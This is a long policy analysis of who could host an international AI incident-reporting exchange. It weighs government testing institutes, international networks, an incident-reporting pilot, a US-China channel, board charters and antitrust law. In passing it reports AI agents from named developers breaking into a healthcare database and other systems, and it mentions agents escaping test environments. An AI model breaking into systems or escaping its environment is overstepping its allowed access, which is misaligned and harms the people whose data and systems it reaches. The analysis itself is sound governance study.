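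The risk to a host's neutrality depends on how its funders pay. FINRA can count on its fees because brokerages have to belong, while the founders of the planned Standards Authority could stop paying whenever they liked. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and open-source representatives to lead the board, which would help, but even an independent board has to consider whether it can pay salaries in six months.

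His plan for companies to provide infrastructure needs more caution than his plan for them to provide money. If Google supplied the computers for testing a rival's model, the rival would worry about its secrets, and if Google's own model were tested on them, Google might be able to see the test questions. With cash, the host could rent machines from several companies and choose which tests to run on each. It would still need each developer to give it free access to the model being tested.

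Under a better arrangement, each developer would pay in advance a fee set by a published formula, such as a share of its training spending. Someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator and repeat some of the evaluator's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Only a law could make every developer pay. Until there is one, the founders could sign three-year contracts with a year's notice, which would at least give the host time to finish an investigation that one of them wanted to stop.

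## Governments and international organisations as hosts

A government can require every developer by law to pay for a host. It can also host a forum itself, and it has no model to sell. It can order a company to hand over records, store them in buildings designed to hold military secrets, and prosecute officials who leak them. It can also bar courts and regulators from using a report against the company that sent it, which no private exchange can do.

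Ministers in a host government may want good news about their own country's developers and bad news about foreign ones. The host also works for the same government as the police and the regulators. American pilots distrusted the FAA with their safety reports because it also regulated them, so NASA took over collecting the reports. A company may also wonder what a foreign host's intelligence services would do with a description of its unreleased model.

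A recent case shows how enforcement can discourage candour. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a national healthcare database in Australia, and Australian leaders said they were considering a response through law enforcement and legislation, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Australia has government researchers who test AI agents and could learn a lot from OpenAI's logs. Unless a law kept the researchers' work separate from law enforcement, OpenAI's lawyers would have to assume that anything the researchers saw could reach the police.

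### The American testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

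CAISI's directors have changed quickly. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and was out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. There is a reasonable case for keeping a former Anthropic employee from judging Anthropic's models, but a conflict-of-interest rule would normally apply before an appointment and allow the person to step aside from particular cases. Because the White House intervened after the appointment, the next director knew that it could do so again.

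That director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting head and still held both posts in November.

CAISI receives $10 million a year (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). On that small a budget, a government tester depends heavily on developers for free access and technical help, and it will struggle to keep engineers those developers want to hire. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

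CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Secrecy might help a host get deeper access, since a developer has less to fear from a report that only officials read. But when CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found a model safe, found a problem and had it fixed privately, or never tested the model.

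On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

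Both sides may be right, since an agency can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The informality is itself a problem. If a published order had moved the centre into the White House, Congress would know which official to question. Under an informal arrangement, someone can phone the centre and ask it to soften a sentence, and its formal superiors at the Commerce Department may never hear about it.

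Trump has separately created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force also includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. If CAISSI's findings reached the Force, a developer that spoke frankly to the centre's engineers would also be informing an official whose agency could sue it.

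The centre's purpose is also unclear now that the White House has persuaded the largest developers to hire their own auditors. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays in that arrangement. The centre could sensibly repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but $10 million would not pay for many.

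### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, and the Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of that. The British institute can therefore employ enough specialists to build its own tests, and can also help fund other evaluators such as METR.

Some developers have given the British institute access that ordinary customers do not get. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on the year's failures, describes hacking tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and ran them without the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, which normally block hacking requests. The institute wanted to measure the most the agents could do. The paper lists these tests among the year's real-world warnings, alongside the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. A government tester that works this way takes risks of its own,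 and an incident exchange should expect reports from it too.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes testing partnerships with the US and British governments, so American developers do not have to choose between them. However, the British institute needs the developers' consent, and sometimes the US government's, to get access to models. Its larger budget did not help when Anthropic declined to submit a model in September.

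The institute still publishes material for outsiders to check, although it decides what to leave out. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, stated that the institute's testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. In 2026 the institute also released an Engineering Playbook for other evaluators.

Britain's institute is close to its head of government too. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. When she moved to part-time roles, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credited her with helping to build the institute and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. She therefore both oversaw tests of the developers' models and worked to bring their industry to Britain. Her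 double role was public, so a sceptical reader of the institute's findings could take it into account, whereas CAISSI's arrangement became known only because former officials talked to a reporter.

### The international network

Both institutes belong to an international network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

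The British government said the new name responded to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name also suits Washington, which is wary of international rules. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that countries should develop their own expertise and use international cooperation mainly to share good practice (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). A network devoted to measurement is consistent with that position.

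#### The joint tests

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, they tested a model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and examined how differences in method affected the results. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

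The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two others judged their behaviour, and people then checked the judgments. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and did not set out to rank the models.

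*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes what each member did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. For the multilingual test, Singapore ran all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other countries' annotators followed. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers. In the agent exercise, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools.

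Canada, like Kenya, has no documented record of running a model in any of the three exercises. Because Canada is rich, Adan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the network divides its work rather than to a lack of money, though they cannot tell from the documents whether the two countries chose their roles.

The division may have affected quality. In the agent exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya, which had Kiswahili speakers, did not control the scoring. Kenyan control might not have fixed the problem, since AI models are generally weaker in languages with less training data. Still, the people best placed to notice a bad score had little say over the scoring method. A network hosted by several states can concentrate control over a test in one or two of them, much as a company host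 can.

The United States helped lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025.

#### What came after the tests

The more recent work of the network (NAAIMES) is mostly guidance. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose a test, keep settings comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and decide which logs to keep. If evaluators in several countries follow the same guidance, a developer will find it harder to dismiss a bad result as a quirk of one laboratory's method.

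Smaller collaborations have also grown out of the network. During the agent exercise, members noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singaporean and Korean institutes were able to follow this up without waiting for the other eight members to agree. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they tested agents for five kinds of data leak on 12 routine office and web tasks, such as taking on a new employee.

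The joint exercises show that ten governments can agree on how to measure a model. They are weak evidence that a developer would trust those governments with an account of its own accident, because none of the exercises required a developer to reveal a secret.

### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments commissioned a regular review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February. Its organisers took care to separate its writers from the governments that support it.

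The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and has ultimate responsibility for its text. More than 30 people write it with him, and together they have full discretion over the content. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback on a draft. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies can also comment. The writers decide which comments to accept, and neither the panel nor the company reviewers can veto the text.

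The secretariat is less international. Nine of the 14 people listed work for Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Quebec AI institute with which Bengio is also affiliated. The British Crown owns the copyright, though an open licence allows others to reuse the text. Under these rules, a British minister who disliked a chapter could not order the writers to change it. But the writers know that the minister could withdraw most of the secretariat's staff before the next edition.

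China nominated a member of the panel, but the printed list of nominating countries does not include the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to take part. Bengio also co-chairs a newer UN scientific panel on AI. That may help the two bodies avoid duplicating work, but it also makes both more dependent on one person's reputation.

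An incident centre could borrow the rule that governments may comment on the findings but not approve them. It would have to protect its files much more carefully, though, because Bengio and colleagues mostly review existing research, so their secretariat handles little confidential information.

### The leaders' declaration and Singapore's pilot

The break-ins of 2026 brought heads of government into the discussion. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration launched by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The declaration asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share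 reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models become dangerously capable.

The declaration is non-binding and creates no new agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Eleven more countries, including France, had endorsed it by the end of October. The United States and China still had not, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

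The day after the launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's reason for staying out is less obvious, because its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, which is close to what the signatories wanted.

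The developers were more enthusiastic than their own government. At the Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn each other (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also supported international reporting of serious incidents, though neither company had to say which government it would trust with its logs.

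#### A small pilot

Norway and Finland hosted a follow-up meeting online on 28 October. The Singaporean press reported that 22 countries and the European Commission took part, while Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* gives 31 countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the incident-reporting pilot at the meeting.

Wong wanted to start with a few willing countries and leave an "elaborate new international architecture" for later. The countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Participation would be voluntary, and reports could come from governments and businesses that use AI as well as developers. Wong noted that most information about the safety of frontier models now comes from the companies that make them, so reports from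 users would let the host check what developers disclose.

There is a good reason to begin with a small group. Suppose each participating government receives the full report, and each has the same chance r of leaking it or passing it to an enforcement agency. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak among n governments is

p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each government has a 1 per cent risk of leaking, the combined risk is 4.9 per cent for five governments and 19.8 per cent for 22. Alder, the invented developer whose agent broke into a payroll company, would accept a leak risk of up to 5 per cent if the host had good analysts. It would therefore join the pilot with five countries but not the one with 22, even though all the governments are equally careful. These numbers are invented, and real governments vary, but adding a member always adds some risk.

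The host could avoid much of this risk by removing names before sharing a report. Only the host would then hold the full version, so the number of members would matter less. But a government whose hospital database had just been breached would want to know whose agent did it, and might not join a pilot that withheld the name.

Wong advised countries to build on existing work but did not propose a host. The OECD is an obvious candidate because it already monitors AI incidents. Its common format for describing incidents could supply the categories that Wong wants the countries to agree on first. But the OECD's monitor relies on press reports, so it offers no evidence that developers would trust the organisation with confidential logs. Chinese developers could also find the OECD unattractive as a host, because the United States is a member and China is not.

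On 9 November, governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Two weeks later, Finland's minister for transport and communications linked a UN summit in Barbados to the September declaration, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported. By early December there was still no public sign that Singapore's pilot had started or found a host. Three overlapping promises to share warnings may also leave a developer unsure whom to contact.

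### A channel between the United States and China

An incident exchange without the United States and China would leave out the governments of most frontier developers. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a separate link between the two countries in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They wrote it after Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing, when China announced that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI.

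An AI system might attack power grids in several countries, or thieves might steal a powerful model and spread it. In such an emergency, the American and Chinese governments would each need to quickly reach someone on the other side who understood the technology. The existing military phone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and it tends to fail when relations are bad. China left it dormant during the dispute over an alleged spy balloon in 2023. American calls on the hotline between the two capitals also went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

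Karson and Koh would therefore have civilian agencies run the channel and use it regularly for routine messages, so that staff on both sides know each other before a crisis. It would carry only technical facts, and neither government would have to send anything. One possible American host is the State Department, which already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear notifications, with CAISI (now CAISSI) supplying the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

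With two hosts, neither government has to store its secrets with the other. Each decides what to send, so this requires less trust than a shared database. But they also learn less, because no analyst sees both countries' reports in full.

The hosts have weaknesses too. CAISI, which would be the American side's source of expertise, has an acting head and a tiny budget. The Cyberspace Administration is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party. It also enforces the rules on Chinese developers, so a developer might hesitate to tell it about an accident, and it would then have nothing to pass on. Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they argue that work on a channel should start anyway because negotiating one takes so long.

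Deciding which incidents belong in the channel is harder. The channel would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state and leave questions of blame to other forums. But in the first days of an incident, nobody may know who is behind an attack, as happened at Hugging Face. If Chinese agents broke into an American hospital network, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to use the channel before they knew whether the Chinese government was responsible. Limiting messages to technical facts helps, because a government can then describe an attack without accusing anyone.

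The proposal covers only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Many of 2026's incidents would not have qualified. This limit keeps the channel free for emergencies but excludes the near misses that Wong wants to collect, so the two projects would not compete.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026, and Xi called for stronger communication. Neither government has since announced a channel for AI incidents.

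| Body | Host or coordinator | United States | China | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network | Britain | Member, but absent from the July 2025 exercise | Not a member | UK government; Adan and colleagues |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Not on the list of nominating countries | Nominated a panel member | Bengio and colleagues |
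| Leaders' declaration, September 2026 | Finland and Norway | Did not sign | Did not sign | The Independent Singapore |
| Bilateral incident channel (proposal) | One or more agencies in each country | Would take part | Would take part | Karson and Koh |

### The Dumfries House Principles

A private body can sometimes bring rival companies together with help from a state that demands little of them. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions between American and European leaders, then hosted confidential talks, drafted ten principles and published them on 4 December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the signatories. Three of the other four companies had not joined NVIDIA's own alliance.

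The King convened the gathering and Ditchley hosted it. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said it would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power" (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026). Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey gave two further reasons: the attraction of Buckingham Palace and Britain's position outside the race between the United States and China (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). Companies also take little legal risk in accepting an invitation from the King, because he can't fine them or demand their records.

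The signatories agreed to little that anyone could enforce. They promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. Ditchley did not try to design regulation, and LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Five competitors could sign because none had to report an accident or open its records. John Lazar, who heads the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers still had to settle who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.

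The White House got more specific promises from most of the same companies, including deadlines for hiring outside auditors. Unlike Ditchley, it can regulate the companies, buy their products and restrict their exports, so they have reason to keep it satisfied, even though it has not said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

Ditchley kept more than two months of talks confidential, although the King later acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". That experience would be useful for hosting meetings. To hold incident reports, Ditchley would also need technical analysts, secure computers and legal protection for the companies that reported, and only a legislature could provide that protection.

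## Boards, secretariats and laws that limit a host's power

A legislature can stop outsiders from using an incident report against the company that sent it. Protecting that company from the host depends mostly on the host's charter, which sets out who sits on the board, who may read what, and how members can change the rules. Several shared bodies have tried such rules, with mixed results. The law also restricts what rivals may tell each other, whatever the charter allows.

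### Nine rules for a charter

| Rule | Abuse it prevents | How members can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for each class of member | The companies that pay most fill the board | They nominate "independents" whose employers they fund |
| High voting thresholds | One bloc passes whatever it likes | It moves decisions to a committee with easier rules |
| Recusal (a director leaves any case involving their employer) | A developer votes on its own accident | Other companies protect it and expect the same favour later |
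| Fixed terms | A founder keeps control indefinitely, or the board sacks an awkward director | A company fills the same seat with one employee after another |
| The secretariat employs its own staff and borrows none from members | An analyst writes up their real employer's accident | Members offer the staff better-paid jobs |
| Restricted access to raw data | Rivals read each other's prompts and logs | A director asks for "context" until the reporter is obvious |
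| Published dissent | The majority presents a disputed finding as unanimous | It declares the dissenter's evidence confidential |
| Outside review | The host hides its own mistakes | The host picks the reviewer and narrows the question |
| A right to leave | A host that turns hostile keeps its members | It keeps their data, or there is no other forum to join |

Some of these rules work well only when combined with another. Restricting access to files does little unless the host logs who opens each one and an outside reviewer can read the log. A fixed term won't protect a director's independence if the director hopes the same board will reappoint them, so a single long term is safer than two short ones.

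The right to leave needs the most careful drafting. If members could take their reports with them, Alder, the invented developer whose agent broke into a payroll company, could end an investigation by resigning. But Alder might never join if the host could keep everything. A reasonable compromise would let Alder leave at any time, but let the host finish open cases and keep the de-identified record.

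A majority that can rewrite the charter can abolish all nine rules, so amendments need the highest threshold of all.

### Votes on a nine-seat board

Suppose companies hold five seats on a board and independent directors hold four. If decisions need only a simple majority, the companies can decide everything alone, and the independent directors can argue against a decision but not block it.

If the charter requires six votes of nine, the companies need one independent. That sounds like a real check, but they can choose whichever of the four is easiest to persuade. Say each independent has a one in five chance of siding with the companies on a bad proposal, and each decides separately. The chance that at least one does so is

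1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

The charter could instead require a majority within each class, which means three of the five companies and three of the four independents. The companies would then have a chance of under 3 per cent of persuading the three independents they need.

| Votes needed | Independents the companies must win over | Who can block united companies | Chance that the companies succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
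| 5 of 9 | None | Nobody | 100% |
| 6 of 9 | One | All four independents together | 59% |
| 7 of 9 | Two | Any three independents | 18% |
| A majority in each class | Three | Any two independents | 3% |

The one-in-five figure is invented, and real directors influence each other, so the percentages only show how quickly the protection grows. It also grows for the companies, because requiring a majority in each class lets three companies veto any rule the independents propose, including one that makes developers report more accidents.

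A veto does most damage when the board has to approve findings. Suppose the secretariat has finished a critical report on Alder, and publication needs six votes. Alder's director leaves the room, as the recusal rule requires, but the charter still requires six votes, so the absence has the same effect as a vote against. The four independents must find two companies willing to embarrass a competitor that may later vote on reports about them.

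A charter can let the secretariat publish findings by default unless six directors object. With Alder recused, the other four companies would need two independent directors to join them to block the report. This default is safer for findings, while requiring a majority in each class of directors suits changes to the charter, where a slow decision does little harm.

### Boards and technical committees at the Linux Foundation

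Linux Foundation projects usually try to keep money from influencing technical decisions by dividing responsibilities between two bodies. A governing board, where the members who pay the most have seats, handles the budget, marketing and legal matters. A technical steering committee decides what goes into the software, and people normally earn a place on it by contributing. At the Agentic AI Foundation, for instance, the board allocates money, recruits members and approves new projects, while the Model Context Protocol's maintainers control its technical direction.

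Paying members therefore get a say in which projects receive staff and publicity, but they can't buy the right to change the code. Anyone can contribute without paying. The separation is imperfect, because a company that employs most of a project's contributors will influence its technical committee, and a board can withhold resources from a project it dislikes.

Open-source software has another protection against biased committee decisions, because everyone can see the code and unhappy contributors can copy it to start a rival version. An incident centre would lack this protection, since nobody could copy its confidential case files to start a rival centre.

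The AI Alliance, which is separate from the similarly named Open Secure AI Alliance, publishes fairly detailed governance rules. It has two legal entities, a charity for research and a trade association for lobbying and commercial standards. Their boards generally stay out of everyday project decisions. Every project must disclose who leads it, how it makes decisions, and where its code, data and funding come from. The rules also ban confidential information from all projects, discussions and events, partly to comply with antitrust law. An incident exchange could copy the disclosure rules but not the ban, because it exists to collect confidential information.

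As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Open Secure AI Alliance had a charter that settles such questions. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports the promise of neutral governance after the transfer from NVIDIA, but names no board, voting rule or procedure for conflicts of interest. The Linux Foundation may be using its standard board and technical committee, but that arrangement does not settle who could read a competitor's logs.

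The draft of SAFE, the alliance's proposed incident exchange, envisions members ranging from model developers to AI users and tool suppliers. Reserving seats for each class would not guarantee balance, because some companies belong to several. NVIDIA develops models, uses AI and supplies tools, so it could compete for seats in all three classes unless the charter limited each corporate group to one class.

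The second problem is that a recusal rule covering only the developer would let its suppliers help judge their own work. Virtualization & Cloud Review reports that SAFE's investigators would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had undermined safeguards that everyone assumed were working. Irregular, the contractor behind several of the 2026 break-ins, would be such a partner.

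### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds a hash, the others can search for copies on their own sites without exchanging the original file.

In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. That September, under pressure from governments, the companies announced they would turn the forum into an independent non-profit. In June 2020 it appointed its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, who had led the US National Counterterrorism Center.

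The change gave the forum its own staff and an Independent Advisory Committee of government officials, academics and civil society groups. But the four founders kept their seats on the operating board, which appointed the executive director and supplied the budget. The advisory committee could make recommendations, and its chair could attend board meetings, but none of its members had a vote on the board.

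Human Rights Watch and other rights groups objected in a joint letter to Rasmussen in July 2020. They worried that nobody outside the companies could check the database for lawful material, such as videos that document war crimes. They also feared that the officials on the committee would press companies to remove speech that governments had no legal power to ban, and that civil society's advice could be ignored.

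Setting up a separate legal entity and hiring a respected director did not change who could dismiss the director or cut the budget. An independent staff may still have been an improvement, and companies under pressure after a massacre may never have been willing to hand their moderation systems to outsiders. Even so, a developer that moved its safety forum into a new non-profit on the same terms would deserve the same criticism.

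### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI began in 2016 with a more balanced board. Its founders, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. Many of its members were non-profits.

Deciding which directors were independent proved harder than counting them. In January 2017 one of the seats outside the founding companies went to Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. The choice was defensible because OpenAI was a non-profit. Two years later, however, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. A charter should therefore require a yearly review of each director's independence and the removal of any who no longer qualify.

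Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It saw a shrinking role for groups like itself, and it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar mass surveillance tools, which some of the Partnership's members were selling.

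Access Now's case is a useful test of balanced boards because its main complaint was not that companies kept outvoting the non-profits. A board can control only what its own organisation does. The Partnership could publish advice on facial recognition, but even a unanimous board could not have stopped Amazon from selling the technology. Equal seats on the board of an AI incident centre would likewise give independents a say over the centre's reports but no power to make a developer fix anything.

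Most non-profit members stayed, and Access Now may have expected a discussion forum to act like a regulator, so its resignation does not prove that the Partnership failed. The resignation also shows that the right to leave gives a member limited power. The letter drew attention to the problem, but the companies lost no access, money or customers.

### MOSAIC, a forum without a secretariat

Participants can also limit a host's power by giving it very little to do. On 21 April 2026, organisations that write AI security guidance met in Arlington, Virginia, because practitioners kept finding that the organisations' documents defined the same terms differently. They formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists seven founding participants, including the training company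 SANS, the US government's standards agency NIST, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance.

MOSAIC has no new committees or secretariat. The participants share their plans on GitHub, a website for joint software projects, and intend to agree on how to define words such as "safety" and "risk". Membership is open to any mature initiative on AI security. The participants had yet to work out how the group would grow and manage its membership.

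OWASP's AI Exchange convened the meeting, with SANS as co-host, and MOSAIC operates under OWASP's governance principles. Even this light form of hosting attracted some competition. On 7 May, AI Exchange founder Rob van der Veer sent OWASP's board a message, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026). He wrote of "OWASP's window of opportunity" and asked the board to approve the GitHub project quickly because other participants might start their own.

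It is reasonable for a non-profit to want credit for its own idea. Whoever runs the GitHub project can still approve edits and remove users, but participants could copy everything and leave at any time, because the documents are meant for publication. MOSAIC therefore has little need for the nine rules. Van der Veer's worst case was a map of the participating initiatives with a few disagreements to resolve, which would still be useful to someone comparing ten security guides. MOSAIC would be a poor model for incident reports, because someone has to keep the names in them secret.

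### Why rivals risk antitrust liability

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two tests courts apply. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that only fix prices or limit output, without studying their effects. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits to competition against the harm.

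Safety alone is a weak defence under antitrust law for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. If frontier developers agreed to delay their models until safety research caught up, a court could reject their defence for the same reason, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

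Rivals can also face antitrust suits for exchanging information, even if they never openly agree to restrict anything. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. Daniel Gladd, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, explained the concern in a 2026 speech, saying that competitors had relied on shared non-public information instead of making the independent decisions that antitrust law requires.

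RealPage was an intermediary, not a landlord, so having a neutral host is not in itself a defence. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reviews two federal appeals court rulings on pricing software and finds that both depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public data. In February 2026 British regulators began investigating hotel chains that may have shared information through a common data provider. An incident centre also pools rivals' confidential information, though it would normally have no reason to collect prices.

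Antitrust risk depends more on what information companies share through a host than on who the host is. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists specific threats, model vulnerabilities, misuse, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer topics. Discussing model capabilities, release dates, training budgets or the pace of development carries more risk. This is awkward for the Frontier Model Forum, because its agreement also covers "capabilities of concern".

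Alder's host could reduce the antitrust risk by removing the model's name and release date before anyone else read the report, which would also protect Alder's identity. The host's lawyers would also have to attend meetings and stop any discussion of product plans, which would give them some control over the agenda. An overcautious or self-interested host could use antitrust as an excuse to avoid a difficult subject, and members would find it hard to argue.

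In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Carmakers had cooperated on technology for cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). AI developers could break European law in much the same way if they agreed not to test or disclose more than their shared standard required. A charter can help by stating that every standard is a minimum.

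### Protection for joint research and standards

Congress has relaxed these rules for some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, testing and the exchange of research results. Courts must weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it automatically. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses, rather than the usual three times that amount.

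Suppose Alder and two rivals jointly studied how agents escape from test environments, and a court later found that the project had cost customers $10 million. The companies would owe about $10 million plus legal costs if they had filed a notification, but could owe $30 million if they hadn't. The Act would not help them if they also agreed to release their next models in the same month, because exchanging marketing plans isn't part of the research. Holland & Knight calls the protection partial and recommends that companies talk to the government before coordinating the pace of development.

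A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, they need open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. The law thus rewards some of the rules that make a host trustworthy. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would struggle to qualify if only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote its standards. Even if it did qualify, the amendment would protect the organisation but not the companies taking part.

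### What officials told the developers in autumn 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September also suggested a narrow antitrust waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He compared combining regulation with an exemption to digging a moat, meaning that it would keep new competitors out.

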